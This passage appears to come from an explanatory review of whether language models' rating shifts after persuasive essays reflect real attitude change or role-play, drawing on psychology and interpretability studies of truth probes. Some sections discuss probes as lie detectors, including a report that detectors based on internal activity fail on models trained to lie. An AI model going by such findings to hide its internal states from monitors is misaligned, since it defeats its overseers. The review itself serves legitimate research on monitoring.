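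Each of four models rated its agreement on a seven-point scale and then wrote a claim contradicting its rating. In a new prompt, the researchers showed the model its earlier rating and reasoning, followed by the contradicting claim. They attributed the claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and said it was based on one of four kinds of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomized trial. For each of the 16 combinations, they took the most common rating in ten runs.

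Their measure, which they call trust elasticity, divides the movement toward the contradicting claim by the strength of the attempt. If $a$ is the source's authority and $e$ the quality of the evidence, each from 1 to 4, then

$$TE = \frac{\text{points moved toward the contradicting claim}}{a \times e}.$$

| Model | Clearly false | Exaggerated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
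| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All four models moved least on the clearly false claims. This is expected if the models were persuaded, since a model with good reasons to reject a claim should be harder to convince. Imitation alone is a weaker explanation, because the prompts had the same form for every claim. But the division makes resistance look stronger than it was. A model that moved two points toward a false claim because of a randomized trial from the World Health Organization would score only $2/16 = 0.125$.

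The division also hides cases in which source and evidence hardly mattered. A model that always moved two points, whatever the source and evidence, would have an average elasticity of

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}}{4}\right)^2 \approx 0.54.$$

Grok 3 scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on the claims about fasting, the ketogenic diet and step counts. On these claims, a more authoritative source never produced a larger shift when the evidence was weak. Grok 3 seems to have shifted by about two points in response to almost any contradiction, which doesn't look like weighing evidence. GPT-4o, by contrast, shifted more for the more authoritative source in about three-quarters of comparisons when the evidence was weak. Qi and Lerman worry that models may be substituting prestige for evidence, though a source's reliability is itself a kind of evidence.

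These shifts were also weakly correlated with the models' internal uncertainty. In Qwen, shifts were larger when the model's stated confidence was higher than its probabilities justified, and in Llama when the model's uncertainty changed more. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.19, so each measure accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in the shifts.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested whether arguments have to be about the question to change a model's answer. Five models answered 30 controversial questions with and without a list of arguments for one side. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 3.3 percent of the statements without arguments and 46.7 percent with them. When the arguments came from another question in the same category, such as politics or religion, agreement was again 3.3 percent, so a general tendency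 to agree with one-sided text can't explain the result.

But swapping the arguments changed their subject as well as their content. Someone who lists reasons to support a policy probably supports it, but a list of reasons to support something else reveals little about their view of that policy. Role-play would therefore produce the same drop. A better test would replace good arguments with bad ones for the same side.

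Another part of the experiment is harder to explain by simple copying. In one version, the prompt told the model that it had already answered "YES" to every argument. This raised gpt-oss-120b's "YES" answers to the main question from 13.3 to only 16.7 percent, while a plain list of arguments raised them to 60.0 percent. When "I agree" replaced "YES," the history of agreement had the larger effect (56.7 percent, against 40.0 for the plain list), although not all five models showed this pattern. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that "I agree" leads a model to answer from a personal point of view, which makes its supposed earlier opinions more relevant. If so, the model was playing the role of someone who had already agreed with the arguments.

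Studies of rebuttals also find signs of more than one process. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models gave in more often when a rebuttal contained fuller reasoning, but that casual, assertive pushback could be more effective than explicit reasoning. Fuller reasoning also makes a rebuttal longer, so length alone might explain some of its effect. Repeating a sentence avoids this problem because it adds length but no new argument. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues repeat the same assertion in the context of a fixed question. A shift after the first few repetitions would be hard to call persuasion.

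Another option is to present both sides. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) gave models 15 cases that had divided appeal judges, with arguments by stronger and weaker advocates. When both sides are in the context, neither sets the tone or identifies the speaker, so a change in the decision is more likely to reflect how well each side argued. The same design would work with a favorable and a hostile essay about Putin.

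Models also respond to different features of arguments than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments with records of which arguments had actually persuaded someone, and finds only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to new ideas and emotional engagement. All of them became harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as an outside observer. The arguments hadn't changed, so the assigned role must have affected how much they persuaded the model.

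A persuaded model should also give the same answer when the question is reworded. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o, try to convince one another of false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris rather than Munich. Success rates fell clearly when the researchers paraphrased the question, which suggests that the models had partly learned which words to give in reply to a particular question. Answers to similar questions about other people mostly stayed correct, but this is less informative, because a model that believed the claim about Roth would have no reason to change them. However, these are older models, and the experiment used facts rather than evaluations.

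### An essay as evidence about its writer

An advantage of the role-play explanation is that it can be written as a calculation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the context as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the speaker's personality. In their account, a model starts with a probability for each personality, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it reads, and answers accordingly.

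To test this, they gave models up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" together with answers typical of, for example, a narcissist. The answers appeared as the assistant's earlier replies, so this was replayed text. The model then answered a new question. If $N$ is the number of earlier answers, the formula for the odds that the model answers in character is

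$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly additional answers lose value. The formula predicts that the probability of an in-character answer will stay low at first, rise steeply and then level off. This is what happened in Llama 3.1 8B. Across five personalities, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's behavior on data left out of the fitting was 0.98. (The full version also includes direct changes to the model's internal activity.)

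The close fit doesn't prove that the model was inferring a speaker. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar curve when the examples taught the model to use the labels "positive," "neutral" and "negative" in the wrong places. That task only requires continuing a pattern, since there is no personality to infer. So the formula describes how evidence in the context accumulates, but it can't distinguish role-play from sophisticated imitation. The researchers also tested only small models, and each concept had only two possibilities.

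The same reasoning can produce a choice effect. In an invented example, a model considers two possible speakers: an admirer of Putin, who would rate him 5, and a critic, who would rate him 1.5. Before any essay, it gives the admirer a probability of 0.05, so its expected rating is

$$0.05 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 1.5 \approx 1.7.$$

Now the context contains a favorable essay that the writer freely chose to write. Suppose an admirer would be 30 times as likely as a critic to write it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the admirer by 30:

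$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 30 \approx 1.58, \qquad P(\text{admirer}) = \frac{1.58}{1 + 1.58} \approx 0.61.$$

The expected rating rises to $0.61 \times 5 + 0.39 \times 1.5 \approx 3.6$. If someone had ordered the essay, a critic might well have written it too. Assuming an admirer would be only 5 times as likely as a critic to write it, the odds that the writer is an admirer are 0.26, the probability is about 0.21, and the expected rating is 2.2.

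| Context | Probability of admirer | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| No essay | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Favorable essay, ordered | 0.21 | 2.2 |
| Favorable essay, freely chosen | 0.61 | 3.6 |

In this example, choice raises the rating by 1.4 points even if the two essays are identical. To produce this effect, the model only has to treat an essay written by choice as better evidence of the speaker's views than one written under orders, and then answer as that speaker. The calculation doesn't include discomfort, a conflict between belief and behavior, or a wish to be consistent.

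The calculation also predicts that an essay will move the rating further when it goes against the model's initial leaning. A freely chosen hostile essay that a critic was 30 times as likely to write would lower the rating only from 1.7 to 1.5, because the model already assigned a high probability to the speaker being a critic. If it had assigned the two speakers equal probability, the shifts and the effect of choice would have been the same size in both directions. GPT-4o showed a similar imbalance in Study 1, where the favorable essay raised its initially negative rating of Putin's impact on Russia by much more than the hostile essay lowered it.

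Running the calculation backward shows how strongly GPT-4o would have had to respond to the essay. Suppose the two speakers would rate Putin's leadership at 6.55 and 1.19, Claude 3.5's estimates for the essay writers in Study 2. GPT-4o's control average of 3.83 then implies a probability of 0.49 for the admirer, and its average of 4.55 after a freely chosen favorable essay implies 0.63, so the essay multiplied the odds of the admirer by about 1.7. The average after an ordered essay was 0.33 points lower than after a freely chosen one, which implies a factor of about 1.3. Very weak evidence about the speaker would therefore be enough to produce the shifts in Study 2. The essay could plausibly be such weak evidence, since an assistant writing what a researcher requested reveals little about its opinions. But two averages can't show that GPT-4o made any such inference, and the factors would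 be different with other speakers.

### Bem and the dissonance theorists

In 1967, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a similar explanation for people. According to his self-perception theory, people often infer their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances, especially when they have no strong feeling to go by. A student who remembers praising something for little money concludes that she must have liked it, whereas a large payment would give her another explanation for the praise.

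To support this, Bem described dissonance experiments to people who hadn't taken part and asked them to guess the participants' attitudes. In one experiment, students had received either \$1 or \$20 for telling someone that a boring task was enjoyable. Bem's observers guessed that the student who received \$1 liked the task more, as the real participants had reported. The observers had no conflict of their own to resolve. A language model rating Putin after an essay is in much the same position, because it has a transcript showing what someone wrote and why.

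Edward Jones and Victor Harris, also in 1967, asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate what the writers really thought. The students rated each writer's support for Castro on a scale from 10 to 70. They rated writers who had chosen their side at about 60 if the essay was favorable and 17 if it was hostile. For writers whose side had been assigned, the ratings were about 44 and 23. The gap between ratings was still about half as large, even though an assigned side reveals little about a writer's opinion.

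GPT-4o's ratings in Study 2 also kept most of their gap when the researchers ordered it to write the essay. This is a problem for dissonance theory, but it is the expected pattern if GPT-4o responds like a reader who judges an essay writer's opinion and makes too little allowance for the order. The comparison is limited because Jones and Harris's students estimated someone else's opinion, while GPT-4o gave a rating as its own. Role-play links the two cases, because a model that answers as the speaker it infers gives its estimate of that speaker's opinion as its own rating.

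Lehr and colleagues count self-perception among the theories that refer to a self, but Bem's observers made the same inference about strangers. A choice effect therefore shows at most that the model uses circumstances to infer what a speaker thinks, not that it treats that speaker as itself.

The dissonance theorists' best answer to Bem was evidence that discomfort matters to attitude change in people. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a pill with no active ingredient before they wrote an essay against their own views. Normally, students who had a choice about writing the essay changed their attitudes, but those who believed the pill would make them tense did not. They could blame the pill for their tension, so they didn't need to reduce it by changing their minds. Students who expected the pill to relax them changed their attitudes even more than usual. Self-perception theory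 doesn't predict these differences, because the essay and the choice were the same in every group.

In 1977, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that self-perception theory and dissonance theory are both right, in different circumstances. When people write something close to what they already think, they infer their attitude from their behavior. When they write something they clearly reject, they feel discomfort and change their attitude to reduce it. By this division, self-perception would explain the shift after GPT-4o wrote essays hostile to Putin's impact on Russia, the side it already leaned toward. Dissonance would explain the larger shift after it wrote favorable essays. But the calculation with two speakers also predicts a larger shift after the favorable essays, and a language model can't take the pill that Zanna and Cooper used to test whether discomfort causes the change.

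## Reading attitudes from the model's internal activity

Zanna and Cooper gave students a pill because they couldn't observe discomfort directly. With a language model whose weights are public, researchers can record every number the model computes between reading an essay and rating Putin. If some of those numbers constitute an evaluation of him, researchers could use them to tell whether the essay changed the evaluation or only the answer. Psychologists once hoped to do the same for people with physiological recordings.

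### The bogus pipeline

Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, explained why the recordings had disappointed researchers. Sweating and pulse show that a person is reacting but not whether the reaction is favorable, and they also change for many other reasons. Jones and Sigall therefore suggested attaching participants to a fake machine that supposedly measures the strength and direction of their feelings. The experimenter stages a demonstration that it works, then asks participants to guess its readings. Jones and Sigall assumed that people would guess honestly because nobody wants a machine to contradict them. In their experiments, people attached to the device were more willing to express negative feelings about Black people and people with physical disabilities. Roese and Jamieson's (1993) meta-analysis of 31 studies found that the technique reliably made people give less socially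 desirable answers, especially when they had to guess the machine's output.

In 1978, Gaes, Kalle and Tedeschi had students argue against toothbrushing, then measured their attitudes with a bogus pipeline. The machine reduced the usual attitude change, and they concluded that students in such experiments only pretend to change their minds to make a better impression. Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, call this conclusion premature. Hardly anyone could believe a case against toothbrushing, so the students probably knew that any agreement they expressed was a lie. After arguing for something less absurd, people might come to believe the things they say to justify themselves.

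Dissonance theorists could also reply that the machine worked like the pill, and that students blamed the electrodes for their tension instead of changing their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper (1983), in *Dissonance Arousal*, found this pattern with real electrodes. In their first experiment, Princeton students who freely chose to list arguments for banning alcohol on campus moved 7.2 points toward the ban on a 31-point scale. Students told to argue for the ban moved only 2.5 points toward it, and students who freely argued against it moved 2.4 points the other way. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the procedure with new students while recording the electrical activity of their skin. Those who freely chose to argue for the ban showed the most arousal but didn't change their attitudes. But attitude change also disappeared in an experiment where students only expected to face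 a bogus pipeline later, and so had no electrodes to blame. It returned when they thought the machine was unreliable, which suggests that some of them had been pretending to change their attitudes.

An internal probe doesn't disturb what it measures, because it only copies numbers out of the model's calculation and adds nothing to the context. Telling the model about the probe would be closer to a bogus pipeline, but the extra instruction could affect the rating. Unlike a pulse reading, a probe also gives a direction, though it is hard to know what that direction represents.

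### How researchers train a probe

A language model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences they can label true or false, run each one through the model, and save the list that one layer produces for the last token. They use the last token because information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a judgment about the whole sentence can't appear any earlier. They then train the probe on these lists and the labels, without the text of the sentences.

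The most common kind is a linear probe. If the saved numbers are $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it computes a score

$$\phi = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n + b$$

and converts it into a probability of "true," $1/(1 + e^{-\phi})$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until true sentences mostly score above zero and false ones below. One can picture each list of numbers as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. The weights then define a direction in that space, and $\phi$ measures how far the point lies along it. Researchers check the probe on sentences they kept out of the training.

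Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used yes/no questions instead of sentences. They put each possible answer into the model's turn and took the numbers at the word "Yes" or "No." This gives a score for both answers, including the one the model wouldn't have chosen. They summarize the scores in a margin. If $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the other answer,

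$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

Here is an example with two questions and invented scores. The researchers counted "no" as the factual answer to both. (Qualia are conscious experiences, such as what it is like to see red.)

| | Score of "no" | Score of "yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With no earlier text** | | | |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | 2.0 | -1.5 | 3.5 |
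| Do you experience qualia? | 1.0 | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| **After a conversation about consciousness** | | | |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | 1.8 | -1.2 | 3.0 |
| Do you experience qualia? | -1.0 | 1.5 | -2.5 |

The margin falls from $3.5 + 1.5 = 5.0$ to $3.0 - 2.5 = 0.5$, which is still positive even though the probe now gets the second question wrong. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating separate margins for general questions and for questions about the conversation's topic. The subtraction cancels anything that raises or lowers both answers equally, so a conversation that made the model's activity look equally less "factual" for both answers would leave the margin unchanged.

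### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their main experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from 2025 since succeeded by Gemma 4. They first trained a probe on general questions with no earlier text, then tested it after a short scripted exchange. In the script, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and gives two wrong answers, one of them that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

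Before this exchange, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to questions it hadn't been trained on. The instruction alone greatly reduced the separation, and the two wrong answers reversed it, so that false answers scored as more "factual" than true ones. A probe trained on yes/no questions about ethics reversed in the same way. Both kinds of probe also reversed in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company, though less cleanly.

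A student who says the opposite of what she thinks in a party game hasn't changed her mind, and it would be strange to conclude that Gemma had changed its view of the solar system. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe had detected something closer to "the right answer to give here." In ordinary use, that matches the factual answer because companies train their models to answer factually.

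To correct for this, they trained a new probe on the general questions, both with no earlier text and after the opposite-day exchange. The labels were the same in both cases, so the probe had to find a direction along which "the sun is larger" scores as factual even when the model is about to deny it. They used this probe in the later experiments, at the layer where it worked best on general questions across all the contexts they planned to study.

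### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The stricter probe still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, from earlier research co-written by Murray Shanahan, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot begins by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed both conversations to Gemma, which hadn't produced either, with the chatbot's lines in Gemma's turns and the chatbot's name changed to Gemma.

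The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

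The probe's scores changed along with the answers. In both conversations, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for the topic became negative. This reversal appeared in every layer from which the probe could read factuality, starting about a third of the way through the model. The original probe, without the opposite-day correction, gave similar results. A probe can therefore pass a hard test in one context and still reverse in another, and testing it on general questions would not reveal the reversal. During the chakras conversation, for example, the probe still worked well on a question about sound in a vacuum.

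People disagree about whether language models have experiences, so the labels for the consciousness questions are debatable. The chakras conversation is a better test because its claims leave less room for disagreement, and the answers there reversed completely.

Several variations help show what caused the reversals. In one, the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could. The internal scores changed much as they had with the replayed text. Similarly, Cummins and colleagues found that ratings of Putin moved regardless of who had supplied the essay. In both cases, small differences in the size of the effect could have gone unnoticed.

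In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's scores swung back and forth, depending on which side's line it was processing. The chakras reversal was also partly reversible. When the researchers added a final exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies, the margin moved well back toward the factual answers without becoming positive. (The margin for general facts shrank too, unexpectedly, though 94.8 percent of those answers were still correct.)

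Stories changed the scores on related questions much less than conversations did. The user asked for a story and the model's turn contained one. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the scores, and one about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious changed them somewhat. If Gemma had merely continued the content of the earlier text, the story about a conscious Gemma should have changed the scores nearly as much as a conversation with one. But the stories also differed from the conversations in other ways. A closer comparison would place the consciousness conversation, word for word, inside a novel.

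The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. These results don't suggest that conversations affect internal evaluations less in larger models.

### The role-play reading and its limits

Lampinen and colleagues, including Shanahan, interpret these results as role-play. They think Gemma's internal activity adapts to the part it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. Their best evidence is the argument between two models, because someone whose beliefs had changed would not change them back every time the other side spoke. The similar effect of replayed text also fits this interpretation, since a script can establish a role whether or not the model wrote it. The weak effect of stories fits too, since stories don't present the model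 as the speaker.

However, the script with two speakers was designed to require two roles, while the consciousness conversation had only one chatbot. A single shift that lasts until the end of a conversation could be role-play, or it could be something that can reasonably be called a temporary belief. The alternation shows that the scores can follow the speaker, but not that they did so in every conversation.

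The researchers acknowledge that they studied few conversations and few concepts, that asking the question may have changed the role the model was playing, and that they don't know the mechanism behind the reversals. They also note that they measured the model's internal activity after the answer was already in place, so the activity they measured can't have caused the answer.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether changing the model's activity would change its answers. They trained a probe on activity from just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes," then steered the model by adding to its activity along the probe's direction. With no earlier text, steering made Gemma say "yes" more often, as intended. After the conversation about chakras, the same steering made it say "yes" less often to questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness,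 the effect was about the same before and after the conversation. So an intervention that works in one context can have the opposite effect in another, and one that works at one point in a long conversation may not work later.

### Two ways to read either result

Suppose researchers had a probe for "Putin is a good leader" and used it after a favorable essay. Either result would have two explanations.

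| After a favorable essay, the rating rises and... | If the probe works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| the probe's score rises | The evaluation changed | The score now reflects something else, such as what an admirer would say |
| the probe's score stays the same | Only the answer changed | The score reflects general knowledge about Putin that no essay would alter |

A probe's weights are fixed after training, but the model's internal activity, which they multiply, depends on the context. Training fits the probe's score to the labels only in the training contexts. In a new context, the score can change because the property the researchers meant to measure has changed, or because some other property that was correlated with it during training has changed.

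In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list properties other than truth that a supposed truth probe could track, such as whether a sentence is true and easy to verify online, true and socially acceptable to assert, or believed by a particular person. The last fits the results on Gemma best. A probe that tracked what the current speaker believes would pass the opposite-day test, because someone playing that game still knows the real answer. It would reverse during the chakras conversation, because the speaker there seems to believe what he says.

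Adding training data doesn't always make probes accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B that did badly on negated sentences, as the earlier section on attitudes described. They then added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the un-negated versions of the scientific facts they were going to test. The probes were still only 53 to 60 percent accurate on the negated facts.

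Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why an accurate probe may not show what the model believes. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about share prices, and you make forecasts by reversing everything he tells you. Your forecasts will be accurate and will depend entirely on him, but they won't be his opinions, and he will still buy shares based on his own. A probe is likewise trained to be accurate, and it may combine the model's activations in a way that the model never does. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore follow Harding, who requires that a system use a representation for its task.

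After a favorable essay, a model's internal activity almost certainly carries information about how flattering the essay was. A probe could predict the next rating well from that information alone, even if the model computed its rating in some other way.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

A result looks most like a bogus pipeline when the rating rises and the probe's score doesn't. This doesn't necessarily mean that the probe has measured the model's real attitude. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this kind of inference for factual questions. Earlier researchers had found that probes were slightly more accurate than models' own answers, and some had concluded that the models were lying.

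Liu and colleagues compared probes with the models' own answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two small models that were already old in 2023. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds. In "confabulation," the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "deception," both are confident, but only the probe is right. They use this term only for consistency with earlier work and don't mean to imply intent. In "heterogeneity," the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

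Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three question sets and common on the third, CREAK, a collection of true and false claims on which the probes also made many errors. Most disagreements arose because the probe or the model was uncertain. In GPT-J, the probe's advantage ranged from less than one percentage point on questions from web searches to more than 20 on CREAK.

On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1 percent correct and the probe's were 88.6 percent correct, while a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5 percent. Each must have contained information that the other lacked, so the answers weren't just distorted versions of what the probe read. The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had been trained on many labeled examples and the models had been given none. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on such examples, its answers were more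 accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets.

Their explanation, that probes and answers draw on different pathways in the model, applies equally well to ratings of Putin. When a probe and an answer disagree about a fact, researchers can look up which is right, but they have no such check for a rating of Putin. Treating the probe as the measure of the model's true attitude would assume what the experiment is supposed to test.

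This uncertainty remains with larger models. *Did you lie* reports that lie detectors work better on more capable models when the models are prompted to lie, but that every detector based on internal activity or word probabilities does much worse on models trained to lie. So a probe tested on a model prompted to hide its opinion of Putin might fail on one whose developer trained it to stay neutral about politicians.

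### From truth to evaluation

All of this concerns truth, for which researchers have labels, and the results are improving. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested probes against Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for belief-like states. Large models did well on accuracy, steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, and probes trained on varied data worked across subjects. Logical coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs in the sense of some standard philosophical theories.

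Even a perfect truth probe would not measure attitudes. To score the sentence "Putin is a good leader," it would have to apply a distinction learned from statements about planets and capitals to a matter of opinion, and its score might reflect how widely people accept the sentence. It could also miss a change in attitude if an essay led the model to give Russian incomes more weight when judging Putin, without changing how it represents the facts about incomes or the war in Ukraine.

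A sentiment probe has the opposite problem. Researchers have long trained such probes to tell whether a film review is favorable, but a review expresses its author's opinion, not the model's. A sentiment probe could score high after an essay praising Putin just because the model had read a lot of praise.

The ethics probe of Lampinen and colleagues comes closer to measuring attitudes, since it sorts answers by whether they are morally right rather than factual. But it relied on questions with agreed answers, and the researchers report it only for opposite day, where it reversed. Internal signals of preference can also vary with the character a model is playing, so an experiment on essays would have to include that variation in its design.

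### What a convincing test would need

The test would need a model with public weights, since the ChatGPT interface that Lehr and colleagues used gives no access to internal activity. Researchers would first ask the model to rate several hundred politicians, films and policies, each in a fresh context, and keep the subjects with stable ratings. They would then train an evaluation probe with these ratings as labels, excluding Putin and related subjects.

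A probe trained only on fresh contexts might just learn to predict the next answer, as Gemma's first probe probably did. The training should therefore include contexts in which the model's answer differs from its evaluation, such as when it is instructed to say the opposite or has just quoted someone who disagrees with it. Cheerful and gloomy texts on unrelated subjects would help to separate the evaluation from the tone. In all these contexts, the label would still be the rating from the fresh context, assuming that none of them changes what the model thinks of a film.

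Researchers can't make that assumption about essays on the subject itself. If they included favorable essays about other politicians and kept the labels fixed, they would train the probe to ignore the change they want to detect. If they raised the labels to match the new ratings, they would train it to confirm the change. If they left such essays out, the probe would be untested in the contexts where they will use it. No choice of training data avoids this problem, so the evidence has to come from changing the internal state and measuring the effect on the ratings.

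The researchers would fix the probe and its layer in advance, then take its score at the end of the question, before the model answers. Sampling adds no noise here, because the same text produces practically the same activity every time. The variation comes from the essays, so the study would need many different ones on each side and on a neutral subject. Suppose the score averages $\phi_0$ after control essays and $\phi_1$ after favorable ones. For a conversation with a favorable essay and activity $h$, the researchers can replace $h$ with

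$$h' = h + \frac{\phi_0 - \phi_1}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The new score is $\phi(h') = \phi(h) + (\phi_0 - \phi_1)$, so on average it returns to the control value, while everything at right angles to the probe's direction stays as it was. They would have to make this change at every token after the essay. Otherwise, later layers could recover the evaluation from positions that nobody had edited.

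The model then gives its rating. In Study 1, leadership averaged 3.905 after control essays and 4.710 after favorable ones. If another model gave the same ratings, and resetting its score brought the second average down to 4.10 (an invented figure), the share of the shift that depends on the probe's direction would be

$$\frac{4.710 - 4.10}{4.710 - 3.905} \approx 0.76.$$

Changes of the same size in random directions should have little effect. The reset should also affect decisions that depend on the evaluation, such as whether the model recommends Putin for a list of effective leaders, without changing ratings of unrelated subjects. It is just as important for researchers to test the reverse intervention by raising the score from $\phi_0$ to $\phi_1$ in a conversation without an essay about Putin and seeing whether the rating rises.

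| Score after a favorable essay | Intervention | Rating | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Reset it to the control value | Falls back | The essay works through the state the probe reads |
| Rises | Reset it to the control value | Stays high | The probe detects the essay, but not what produces the rating |
| Stays the same | Raise it without an essay | Rises | The state matters, but the essay works in some other way |
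| Stays the same | Raise it without an essay | Stays the same | The probe probably isn't reading an evaluation |

The third row would be the best evidence that an essay had changed only the model's answer. The first row would show that the shift passes through an internal state, though that state might be the model's estimate of the speaker's opinion rather than its own opinion.

The researchers could test this by adapting the argument between two speakers. After the favorable essay, they would add a critic of Putin to the conversation and measure the score at each speaker's turn, and again when the user asks the assistant for its own rating. If the score matched each speaker's view and then returned to the control value for the assistant, the essay would have changed only a role's evaluation. If the assistant's score stayed high after both had spoken, and resetting it still lowered the rating,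 role-play would be a less natural explanation, although someone defending that explanation could say that the assistant is a role too.
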